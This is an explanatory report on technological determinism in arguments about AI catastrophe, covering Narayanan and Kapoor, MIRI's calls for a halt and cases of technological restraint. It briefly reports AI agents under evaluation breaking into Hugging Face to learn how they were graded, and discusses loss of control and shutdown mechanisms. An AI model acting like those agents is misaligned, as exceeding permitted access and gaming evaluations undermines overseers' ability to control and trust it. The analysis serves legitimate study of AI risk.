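# Hard, soft, nomological and unintended-consequence technological determinism in arguments about AI risk

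## What technological determinism claims and how it entered the AI risk debate

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic, that it largely determines social change, or both. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have argued over it since the nineteenth century, usually using mills, factories and railways as examples. In the 2020s the argument spread to artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and campaigners warn that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Some critics reply that people who give this warning rely on technological determinism, because they treat AI as a force that will arrive and have its effects whatever people decide.

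### Two theses under one name

The definition joins two claims. The autonomy thesis holds that technology develops along a path people do not effectively choose. The shaping thesis holds that technology determines the form society takes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew much the same distinction in *Marx and the Machine* (1984). He observed that believing machines make history means believing that technical change causes social change. The stronger claim that technology is the "prime mover" of history also requires that nothing social causes the technical change.

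Either thesis can be true without the other, as the bicycle illustrates. Suppose bicycle design could only have ended in the low machine with two equal wheels, whatever riders and makers wanted, but the machine changed little except how people spent their Sundays. The autonomy thesis would be true of the bicycle and the shaping thesis false. Now suppose riders and makers chose the low machine from several designs that worked, and once it was cheap, it determined how far from work people lived and whom they met and married. Then the shaping thesis would be true and the autonomy thesis false.

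MacIntyre (2015), in a doctoral thesis in philosophy, also treats determinism as two logically independent claims, though he thinks the evidence for them is connected, and he defends both as plausible. Unlike this report, he calls the claim about how technology changes the "inexorability thesis" and reserves "autonomy" for the other claim. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, distinguishes two versions of the claim about technical change. The first is that technology moves from lower to higher levels of development, and the second is that it does so through a single sequence of necessary stages. Only the second is determinist, so a forecaster can expect AI systems to grow more capable without believing that their development follows a fixed sequence.

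Philosophers also use "determinism" for the metaphysical doctrine that every event follows from earlier events and the laws of nature. This doctrine gives technology no special role. Someone who accepts it can consistently hold that parliaments, customers and engineers decide what gets built, since their decisions are among the causes. It is also possible to be a technological determinist while believing that chance affects everything, as long as one expects the same machines to be built despite the accidents. Chandler (1995) compares technological determinism to biological determinism, which explains social life by genes or physiology. Biological determinism is the better comparison because both views single out one kind of cause.

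MacKenzie reports the critic Raymond Williams's observation that "to determine" can mean to compel from outside, but can also mean to set limits, as when lawyers speak of the determination of a lease. In the second sense, technology limits people's options, but people still choose among them. Much of the disagreement about determinism is over how strong the determining is and where it comes from, so scholars have sorted the claims into hard, soft, nomological and unintended-consequence forms.

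### From Marx's mills to the constructivists

The most famous determinist sentence is an aside from the 1840s in which Karl Marx says that the hand-mill produces feudal lords and the steam-mill produces industrial capitalists. *Technological Determinism*, a set of university course notes, classifies it as hard determinism, along with the preceding line, where Marx writes that people who change their mode of production change all their social relations.

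The sentence is shaky as history. MacKenzie cites research by the medievalist Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because central water-mills made it easier to exact dues from the peasants. If so, the lords' power strongly influenced which mill people used.

Marx may not have been a technological determinist, though his followers read him as one. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, wrote in 1921 that the development of technology determines the form of society. MacKenzie replies that this reading makes two further assumptions. It equates Marx's "forces of production" with technology, although Marx also counted human labour and skill among them, and it assumes that those forces develop independently of social relations. In Marx's one long discussion of machinery, in the first volume of *Capital*, it is mostly the relations between owners and workers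 that shape the machines. MacKenzie grants that several passages from the 1840s and 1850s do support a determinist reading.

The main academic reaction to technological determinism is social constructivism, the view that social groups, interests and interpretations decide what a technology becomes and does. Its central argument, as Feenberg presents it, is that technical criteria usually leave more than one workable solution to a problem, so people make the final choice, and that the definition of the problem often changes while they are solving it. His example is the early bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied. Sportsmen rode a machine with a high front wheel, which at the time was necessary for speed but made it unstable. A "safety" design with equal wheels was better for riders who wanted transport. The two designs coexisted for years. Later improvements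 all went into the safety design after it prevailed, so the high-wheeler now looks, wrongly, like a clumsy early version of it.

This is good evidence against the claim that technology must develop in a single sequence, but weaker evidence about how much people can choose in general. One case of two rival bicycle designs does not show how often rival designs exist or how much the choice between them matters.

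Feenberg argues against the shaping thesis using the debate on the English Factory Bill of 1844. Factory owners treated child labour as a requirement of the machinery. Their spokesman, Sir J. Graham, warned that shorter hours for women and children would clash with the machines' depreciation cycle, lower wages and prove fatal in foreign competition. Regulators eventually imposed the limits anyway. Factory work became more intense, and children became pupils who later entered the labour market with skills and discipline that designers of new machinery came to take for granted. Employing children had been a choice, not a technical necessity. But the episode does not show that machines had little influence, because Lord Ashley, who led the case for regulation, complained that improved machinery was replacing men with women and children, and the record supports him on that point as much as it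 supports Feenberg.

By the time AI entered the discussion, "determinist" had become an accusation, and Chandler notes that modern sociologists often use it as a term of abuse. For *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe reviewed 60 works, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for the phrase "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals on technology and society. He describes it as mostly a term critics use to dismiss other people's claims. His sample comes from one scholarly field. Outside that field, according to Feenberg, people in business and government commonly treat technical progress as an external force that society must adjust to.

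Part of the hostility to technological determinism is moral. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, objects that it leaves no space for human choice and "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use" (quoted in STS Infrastructures, *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?*, 2019). Her objection is a reason to dislike the doctrine, or to watch who benefits from it, but it is not evidence that the doctrine is false. Wyatt herself warns her colleagues against ignoring determinism in the hope that it will go away.

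### The charge against AI catastrophe arguments

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor brought the dispute into the AI debate with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and do not use "normal" to mean minor. They object to both utopian and dystopian forecasts that treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They write that their own frame rejects technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent that helps determine its own future. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes the passage in full. Narayanan and Kapoor imply that the superintelligence view is deterministic by rejecting determinism and presenting their frame as the alternative to that view.

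*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) instead describes a long causal chain between a new AI capability and its effects on society. It argues that society feels the benefits and harms of AI when people deploy it, and that individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points along the chain. Narayanan's slides, titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the chain into stages and give an example of each. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a new method. A code editor built on it is a product. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes last, as people and institutions change around the technology. Each stage has its own speed limits. On this view, many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

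This counts much more against the shaping thesis than against the autonomy thesis. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. They mention Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on the other side of the debate. They call his 2021 predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but his predictions about its social impact were mostly wrong. A predictable path may still be a chosen one, but Narayanan and Kapoor do little to show that the path of AI capabilities could easily have been different.

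Narayanan and Kapoor have restated the position several times in 2026. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the effects will take decades and people have "a lot of collective agency" in shaping them. In May he and Kapoor published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their case about jobs but doubted their case about safety. They reply that the two arguments are separate, because slow adoption protects jobs for a while but does not hold back attackers, who don't have to retrain an organisation or satisfy a regulator. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, meaning defences spread across society.

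One argument in the May essay is in tension with Kapoor and Narayanan's rejection of determinism. They argue against trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, on the grounds that the core techniques are common knowledge, that rival states can match the leading systems within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They may well be right, but they are still claiming that the technology will spread despite serious efforts to prevent it, which puts them closer to the autonomy thesis than their slogan suggests.

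Kapoor and Narayanan's longest recent statement, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), responds to events that summer. Hundreds of AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had gained access to the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan say the AI safety community largely saw such incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. They present their own account as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. It builds on the 2025 guide, where they argued that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, and that keeping them under control does not look especially hard.

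The critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that gradual effects do not make a technology normal. It holds that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from all earlier ones, and that the case for alarm does not require a sudden leap to superintelligence. The objection seems right as far as it goes. The shaping thesis does not require technology to act quickly, so evidence about the speed of adoption cannot settle whether catastrophe arguments are determinist.

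Few people call themselves technological determinists, so any determinism in an argument has to be identified from its premises. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (May 2026) takes as its example a video in which US senator Bernie Sanders warns that AI could wipe out the working class, and notes that he never uses the term "technological determinism".

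### The catastrophe argument in four premises

Sceptics have also asked for those premises. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to the probability people assign to an AI catastrophe, calls for a careful look at the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind them. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* gives a hostile summary of the popular version, in which AI systems approach a sharp transition to superintelligence and may escape control, adopt their own goals and possibly wipe out humanity. The argument has four premises.

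- Building premise: someone will build AI systems able to overpower human control.
- Control premise: such systems may pursue aims their makers did not intend.
- Deployment premise: people will give such systems enough reach to do catastrophic harm, or the systems will gain it.
- Correction premise: society will fail to notice and repair the problem in time.

The popular version omits the correction premise, although most of Narayanan and Kapoor's points about resilience concern it. Their causal chain also challenges the deployment premise, and they are confident that people could survive an AI's unintended aims by controlling it without aligning it. They dispute the building premise as well, because they think superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. That objection concerns what is technically possible, and someone could raise it without any view on determinism.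 The control premise does not require AI to be conscious. Breakthrough Journal's contributors doubt that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, but still hold that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

Advocates of the argument differ in how strong a conclusion they draw from it. Some conclude only that the risk is large enough to be worth acting on. Others think catastrophe is nearly certain, often on the condition that someone builds the systems. The article in Persuasion was a response to Andrea Miotti, who wants an international treaty to ban superintelligence and so presumably believes that governments could still decline to build it. For such an advocate, the premise that superintelligence will be built is a prediction of what will happen if nobody intervenes.

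A stronger conclusion requires more confidence in each premise. If the "may" in the control premise is read as "will", and each premise is given a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe by this route is the product of the four probabilities. At 50 percent each, that chance is about 6 percent, which many people would think worth considerable effort to reduce. At 90 percent each, it is about 66 percent. To claim 95 percent, an advocate needs nearly 99 percent on every premise, and so has to explain why laws, treaties, engineering and changes of mind would have almost no effect on any of the four.

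## Sorting determinist claims by strength and by source

The labels "hard", "soft", "nomological" and "unintended-consequence" come from two different classifications of technological determinism. "Hard" and "soft" describe how much technology leaves to social choice, while "nomological" and "unintended-consequence" describe where the apparent compulsion comes from. Most scholars would use "hard determinist" for someone who thinks that no law, treaty or change of mind could do much to avert an AI catastrophe. A claim can take one label from each classification, so two people who agree that an outcome is unavoidable may disagree completely about why.

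### Hard and soft determinism

The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx drew the distinction between hard and soft determinism in their introduction to *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). A set of course notes on that introduction, *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, defines a hard determinist as someone who believes that the power to bring about change comes from technological advances themselves. A soft determinist places technology among social, economic, political and cultural causes.

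These definitions are about where the power lies, but they also imply how strong a claim is. If technology has all the power, the outcome is the same whatever people do. Soft determinism, in which technology shares the power with other causes, covers a wide range of views, from those in which people's responses can change the outcome a lot to those in which they can change it very little.

A claim is hard determinist only if it makes technology a sufficient condition for an outcome, one that brings it about whatever else happens. A later wording has caused some confusion by including necessary conditions too. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) quotes the communication scholar David Gunkel, who wrote that hard determinism makes technology "the sufficient or necessary condition for social change", while soft determinism makes it a key factor that may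 help change along. A printing press is necessary for a printed newspaper but not sufficient, since a town can own a press for decades without having a newspaper. An AI catastrophe likewise requires AI, so if a necessary condition were enough, everyone who thought such a catastrophe possible would be a hard determinist.

### Bimber's three accounts

In a 1990 article on Karl Marx, the political scientist Bruce Bimber asked where the compulsion comes from and distinguished three things people might mean when they call technology a determining force.

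- On a nomological account (from *nomos*, Greek for law), technology, and through it society, follows laws that hold independently of human will.
- On an unintended-consequence account, technology escapes control because its effects are not those its makers or users intended.
- On a norm-based account, technology seems autonomous because people have adopted norms, such as efficiency, that put it beyond question.

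The abstract of Bimber's 1990 article uses "Logical Sequence Accounts" for what later writers call "nomological" accounts. Bimber revised the argument for a chapter in Smith and Marx's volume *Does Technology Drive History?* A review of the same title on the blog The Frailest Thing lists the chapter's three accounts as normative, nomological and unintended consequence.

The older name, "logical sequence", suggests that machines succeed one another in a fixed order, which is the autonomy thesis. The reviewer describes the account under its newer name, "nomological", as a law-like relationship between technological causes and social effects, which is the shaping thesis. His representative example is a classic essay in which the economist Robert Heilbroner asks both why technology evolves in the order it does and how it affects social relations. The nomological label therefore has to cover both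 theses, and anyone who uses it should specify which one they mean.

Bimber also set two conditions for calling a claim technological determinism. The claim must be strictly deterministic, meaning that the outcome could not have been otherwise. It must also rest on features of technology itself, or it is some other kind of determinism.

Only the nomological account passes both parts of the test. A norm-based account fails both. If engineers and officials pursue efficiency because they value it, the compulsion comes from their values, which could change. An unintended-consequence account fails because people might have prevented an unforeseen effect if they had known about it, so the effect was not necessary. Unforeseen effects are also not unique to technology, since tax reforms have them too.

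The nomological account passes the test, but Bimber, using Karl Marx's thought as his case study, concluded that any theory of history strict enough to pass would be implausible. According to the review, he therefore urged scholars to drop the language of determinism when they discuss technology's effects on society.

### Dafoe's continuum

Dafoe objects that Bimber's definition excludes nearly everyone who takes technology's effects seriously. A historian might think that the railway had more effect than any politician on where Americans lived, but not that a law of history required this. Under Bimber's definition, this historian is not a determinist, although other historians call this sort of view determinist.

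Dafoe proposes a continuum instead. The more a claim emphasizes technology's autonomy and its power to shape society, the more determinist it is, and it can count as determinist without being extreme. He also argues that determinists and constructivists can both be right when they study history at different scales. Paragas and Lin also prefer a continuum to a dichotomy, but theirs runs from technological determinism to social determinism, the view that society determines how technology develops.

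Bimber's definition better fits how philosophers normally use "determinism", which is for a doctrine that does not come in degrees. But Dafoe's seems more useful, because a category that contains only implausible theories mainly helps people who want to dismiss a view.

How serious a criticism it is to call an AI catastrophe argument determinist depends on the definition. On Bimber's test the charge would be serious, but it would probably fit very few of the people it is aimed at, since even those who think catastrophe nearly certain often campaign for governments to prevent it. On Dafoe's continuum the charge fits many more people, but it isn't an objection unless the critic also shows that the argument gives technology more weight than the evidence supports.

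Some current writing on AI risk blurs the differences in strength between determinist claims. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios for AI catastrophe, cites Dafoe for technological determinism "in its strong form", the view that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. The paper objects that this view does not hold across much of human history. That may be right, but it rules out only one end of Dafoe's scale. The paper also credits determinism with drawing attention to constraints that almost any future AI will face, such as the energy that physical systems need. Someone can accept such constraints without holding anything close to the strong form.

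### Writing down how strong a claim is

Some notation helps keep strength apart from source. Let T mean that a dangerous AI capability is within technical reach, and let C be catastrophe. Let s be a social response, such as regulating the capability, building defences against it, ignoring it or declining to build it. Then P(C | T, s) is the probability of catastrophe given that the capability is within reach and society responds in way s.

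- Hard determinism: P(C | T, s) is close to 1 for every response open to society.
- Soft determinism: P(C | T, s) varies with s, but T raises the risk under most responses.

If T made no difference to the risk under most responses, neither kind of determinism would be true.

In an invented example of a soft claim, the probability of catastrophe is 60 percent if companies race without rules, 20 percent under strict licensing and 1 percent if nobody builds the system. For a hard claim, the three figures might be 97, 96 and 95 percent. The 95 percent figure looks absurd, because it is hard to see how a system that nobody builds could cause a catastrophe.

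A hard determinist has to reply that society cannot choose not to build a technology, because somebody will always build it. The hard claim therefore needs both halves of determinism. Under the autonomy thesis, society cannot refuse the technology, and under the shaping thesis, its remaining responses are useless. Much of the dispute over hard determinism is about which responses are available to society.

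The notation also separates determinism from pessimism. Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 95 percent chance that companies will race and a 95 percent chance of catastrophe if they do, but that refusing to build would cut the risk to nearly zero. Her overall probability of catastrophe is at least 90 percent (0.95 × 0.95). She is still a soft determinist, because she thinks people could choose not to build, even though she expects them to choose badly.

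*Why do we need social singularity?* also uses "determinism" for a method of writing scenarios that gives priority to technical momentum. In the notation, the writer picks one response s, often without mentioning it, and follows the technology from there. This can produce bad forecasts, since institutions and interests help shape the technology. But a writer who holds the response fixed has not claimed that other responses would fail.

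These probabilities do not show why a response fails, since a law of history and a norm that everyone shares could give the same figure for every s. The cause matters to anyone who wants to lower the risk, because a campaign might change a norm but could not change a law of history.

### Three cases from the history of technology

The table combines the two classifications. For cases outside AI, T stands for the technology and C for the outcome people attribute to it.

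| Source of the apparent compulsion | Hard: same outcome under every open response | Soft: outcome varies with the response |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Child labour in the mills, as factory owners described it | Edison's high-resistance lamp |
| Unintended effects | (no example here) | Chicago's grain market after the railway |
| Norms | (no example here) | Child labour in the mills, as Feenberg describes it |

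Bimber's reasoning implies that the two cells without examples should stay empty, because neither unintended effects nor norms make an outcome strictly necessary. Dafoe disagrees about the cell for unintended effects, arguing that unforeseen effects can add up to hard determinism.

Edison's lamp shows that people can still have a choice when the compulsion comes from a law. In the late 1870s, Thomas Edison set out to replace gas lighting in homes and offices with electric lighting. *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes from New York University's engineering school, reconstructs his problem from a 1995 article by the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti.

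Arc lights could run in series, on a single loop of wire, but then one switch turned them all on or off. Gas customers could control each light separately. To match that, Edison had to connect his lamps in parallel, giving each its own path between the supply wires. The supply wires then had to carry the combined current of all the lamps.

The power wasted in a wire is its resistance multiplied by the square of the current. A lamp's power is its voltage multiplied by its current, so a 100-watt lamp can draw 10 amps at 10 volts or 1 amp at 100 volts. At 1 amp, the same supply wire wastes only a hundredth as much power. By Ohm's law, resistance is voltage divided by current, so the 1-amp lamp needs a resistance of 100 ohms, whereas the 10-amp lamp needs 1 ohm. Thicker supply wires would have reduced the waste from low-resistance lamps, but they cost too much. Vincenti concluded that, given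 Edison's goal, the laws of electricity and the cost "left no logical alternative" to a high-resistance lamp.

Vincenti denied that this was technological determinism in any simple sense. The laws constrained Edison only after he had decided to imitate gas lighting, and he could have decided otherwise. The lamp therefore counts as soft determinism. It is an example of conditional inevitability, meaning that an outcome is certain if someone takes a particular step, but it is not certain that anyone will.

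The lecture notes add that Ohm's law is only approximately true of real conductors, so the constraint can never be absolute. This is correct but makes little practical difference, because impurities in a wire would not close a gap of roughly a hundredfold. The cost constraint is less secure, since the price of metal depends on both markets and physics.

The Chicago grain market belongs under unintended effects, because nobody laid railway track to create it. When railways began to carry grain in bulk, merchants needed new ways to store and sell it. Chicago ended up with the grain elevator, a large storage building, and the futures market, where traders agree today on a price for grain to be delivered later. Little (2008) argues in *technological inevitability* that several other arrangements would have worked roughly as well, so the ones that emerged in Chicago were contingent.

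The answer depends on how finely the outcome is described. Once grain arrived by the trainload, some large-scale system for storing and selling it was very likely, but the particular system that Chicago adopted was much less likely. According to the review, Thomas Misa, another contributor to Smith and Marx's volume, argues more generally that determinist claims about society at large do not survive close study of particular cases, but that close study also hides the large trends.

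"AI catastrophe" covers many possible events, so it is easier to defend as likely than any single scenario. A critic who shows that one scenario depends on avoidable choices has not shown that the others do.

Child labour in the mills is the most difficult of the three to classify. The owners' case against the Factory Bill amounts to a hard claim based on economic laws, and it was false, because regulators later imposed limits that changed the outcome.

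The source of the pressure is less clear. If owners could have made a decent profit without the children but kept them on because they took it for granted that output should be maximized, the pressure came from a norm, as Feenberg's reading suggests. But if foreign mills would have undersold any owner who stopped employing children, the pressure came from competition, which fits none of Bimber's accounts well. This pressure was neither a norm, since an owner who stopped caring about efficiency would still have lost customers, nor a feature of the machines. Dafoe makes this kind of competition the main mechanism in his own theory of determinism.

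If competition was the source, how much a response could change the outcome also depended on who was responding. A single owner who sent the children home would have changed little beyond his own mill. Parliament could change the rules for all British mills at once, but not for foreign ones.

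## Hard determinism and whether any social response would change the outcome

Someone can be a hard determinist about AI in two ways. The hard building claim is that someone will build AI that can overpower human control, whatever anyone else decides. The hard outcome claim is that AI will end in catastrophe, whatever anyone does.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to hard determinism about whether a technology gets built when he told the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible." The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) is an essay against that idea. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) describes the belief that innovations in general are unstoppable once people start working on them, and he thinks it is exaggerated in the case of AI.

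Altman's remark implies nothing about catastrophe. A person can be certain that AI of this kind is coming and still expect engineers to make it safe. The hard outcome claim is stronger, because a system that nobody builds cannot cause a catastrophe. Let B mean that somebody builds such a system, and keep the earlier notation, in which T means that it is within technical reach, C is catastrophe and s is society's response. Then:

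P(C | T, s) = P(B | T, s) × P(C | B, s)

Under the hard building claim, someone will almost certainly build the system, whatever the social response. Under the hard outcome claim, catastrophe will also almost certainly follow, whatever the response. Under conditional inevitability, catastrophe is almost certain if someone builds the system, whatever the response, but it remains open whether anyone will. If catastrophe were 98 percent likely once someone built the system, a treaty that cut the chance of building it from 90 percent to 20 percent would cut the risk of catastrophe from about 88 percent to about 20 percent.

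### The claim in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The best-known statement of conditional inevitability about AI is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. The book's thesis, quoted in Lawfare's review, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI.

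This outcome could be avoided only if nobody builds superintelligence, or if somebody builds it later with much better techniques and understanding. Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible. They think people could solve it by trial and error, as with other scientific problems, if a failed attempt did not risk killing everyone.

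Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, which some readers miss. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, they believe that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines and that these will inevitably kill everyone, which would commit them to both hard claims. But the review's own subtitle describes their book as a proposal to "effectively outlaw" AI progress, and there would be little point in outlawing it if nobody could prevent it.

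Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hard determinist claim that superintelligence will be built whatever society does. In "Can a technology really be stopped?", on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list technologies and trades that governments already restrict, from uranium enrichment and new medicines to hairdressing, which requires a licensing exam in every US state. They think that governments regulate most technology too much, and that the obstacle to a ban on superintelligence is that people do not understand the threat.

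### Is MIRI's position determinist?

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos about AI, partly on whether they treat AI's development as inevitable or leave room for human agency. The manifestos are by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to speed up, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harms that AI already causes. The paper calls MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic" because it treats human disempowerment or extinction as virtually certain without immediate, radical action. The paper also acknowledges that MIRI sees a narrow window in which international policy could prevent this.

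The text they analysed, MIRI's *The Problem*, does not make the hard outcome claim. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response, but say such a response can avert catastrophe. They want governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI development by tracking the specialised hardware, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and setting up a chain of command for ordering a shutdown. MIRI also wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves.

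Oldenburg and Papyshev use "determinism" for the view that an outcome is certain unless people intervene. By that standard, a doctor who says an untreated infection will kill a patient is a determinist about infections. Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three manifestos, including DAIR's, although DAIR holds that refusing to build a harmful technology is a legitimate choice. A definition that covers DAIR is too broad to show much about technological determinism.

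Their more useful criticism is that MIRI leaves only two options, a global halt or extinction. MIRI does reject almost every option in between. It argues that a cautious company that stops does nothing to stop incautious ones, and that oversight by the US and a few allies would not be enough. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would work, because too few experts could tell a good solution from a fatal one. So MIRI thinks catastrophe is very likely under most of the responses it discusses and much less likely under a global halt. Anyone who accepts this but thinks a global halt is politically impossible is left with the hard outcome claim.

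MIRI says that solving alignment could take several generations of researchers and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that much time. This pessimistic view is still a forecast about what people will do, since an effective halt to AI development would give researchers the time.

### The fatalism argument

MIRI's calls for a halt are hard to reconcile with the hard determinist claim that no social response would change the outcome. The same is true of any other warning about AI that comes with a recommendation for preventing disaster.

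1. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is the same under every response open to society.
2. Advice on preventing catastrophe recommends a response because it would make catastrophe less likely.
3. If the supposition is true, no response does this, and the advice is pointless.
4. So anyone who sincerely gives such advice believes that the supposition is false, and does not hold the full hard view.

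Most of the prominent people who warn of extinction think a social response could change the outcome. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. In *AI is not inevitable*, the founder of the nonprofit Evitable warns that the race to build AI smarter than people might lead to extinction, and describes his organisation as a bet that society will reject AI.

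One of several ways to escape the argument is to hold a slightly weaker view. Hard determinism as defined earlier allows small differences, such as 97 percent under one response and 95 percent under another. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by two percentage points saves 160 million lives in expectation. Someone with these beliefs is very nearly a hard determinist and still has an excellent reason to give advice.

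A social response could also matter by delaying catastrophe, even if it couldn't prevent it. The hard outcome claim is about whether catastrophe happens, not when. If a treaty could move a certain catastrophe from 2035 to 2075, it would give people forty more years. MIRI wants delay for a different reason, because it hopes researchers would use the time to make superintelligence safe.

A person can think hard determinism is likely without holding it outright. If she gives it a probability of 90 percent, she can reasonably act on the other 10 percent, because her actions can change the outcome only in that case. A warning can also have a purpose other than prevention. For example, patients often want to know that an illness is terminal even when no treatment exists.

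So the fatalism argument refutes only the combination of the strict hard view with sincere advice on prevention. It also concerns what people believe, and people can hold inconsistent beliefs. A critic could reply that even if a campaigner sincerely recommends a treaty, her own account of why companies and states are racing to build AI implies that no treaty could stop them. To answer this, the campaigner needs evidence that society could choose restraint.

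Yudkowsky and Soares's answer depends on changing what governments believe. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that no government would race towards a technology it expected to kill its own people. They concede that some state might take the gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Borretti's *On Inevitability* similarly argues that the economic value of superintelligence does not make it inevitable, because humans probably would not receive the benefits.

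The case for a treaty is weak here because governments would have to accept something close to Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the danger, and few experts do. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10 percent over 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, although he has put his own estimate above 50 percent. Ten percent is much closer to the odds at which Yudkowsky and Soares expect some state to gamble than their own estimate is. They reply that a coalition of major powers could deter such a state, by military force if necessary, and cite the US strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

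### Technologies that people have held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made an early case for considering restraint. She observed that people who fear a machine that will seize control of the world often respond by trying to build a safer one first, and argued that it is worth at least considering not building one at all. Matuschak's reading notes on the essay, which share its title, list Grace's examples of valuable technologies that safety concerns have slowed, including medical research, nuclear energy, genetics and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate).

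AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, went on to study such cases in detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The geoengineering entry in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value that large countries and global organisations have passed up at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) introduces further studies by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger of nuclear power and of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

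The geoengineering case shows that a large benefit does not guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI companies sell what they make, whereas most of geoengineering's benefit would presumably be avoided climate damage around the world, which nobody can collect as revenue. Restraint should be easier with AI in another respect, though. AI Impacts counts only cases in which the harm would fall on others, but on MIRI's account superintelligence would kill its builders too, so a government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop.

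It is hard to tell how common restraint is. Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed about 160 candidate cases, but says that many need much more analysis. A list of successes also cannot show how often restraint fails.

Sandberg's survey in *Differential Technology Development* includes failed attempts to restrict technologies. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but code was too easy to move across borders. Sandberg counts among the successes a 1977 convention against military weather modification and a 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. Some successes were fairly easy. He says countries managed to restrict human reproductive cloning because very few people wanted it.

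Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. AI has features of both. The most capable systems currently need enormous data centres, and Borretti notes that only the US and China are really in the race, although even North Korea has built nuclear weapons. But the incentives are very strong, and both governments and several companies would have to stop.

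He also found, more encouragingly for a halt, that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect the use of a technology, because researchers and companies mostly work in the open and want to stay within the law. Decades of prohibition have not stopped recreational drug use, but they have drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a ban on building it would mainly be a ban on research.

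*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because few countries have the wealth, skills and institutions to invent at the frontier, while many can copy an existing design. Nuclear weapons are therefore harder to control than superintelligence in one respect, since governments began trying to control them after somebody had built them.

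These cases refute the general rule behind Altman's remark, that people will develop whatever is possible, but they do not show that AI will be another exception. It will be one only if somebody stops, and some AI companies briefly stopped in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), reported that the company also kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

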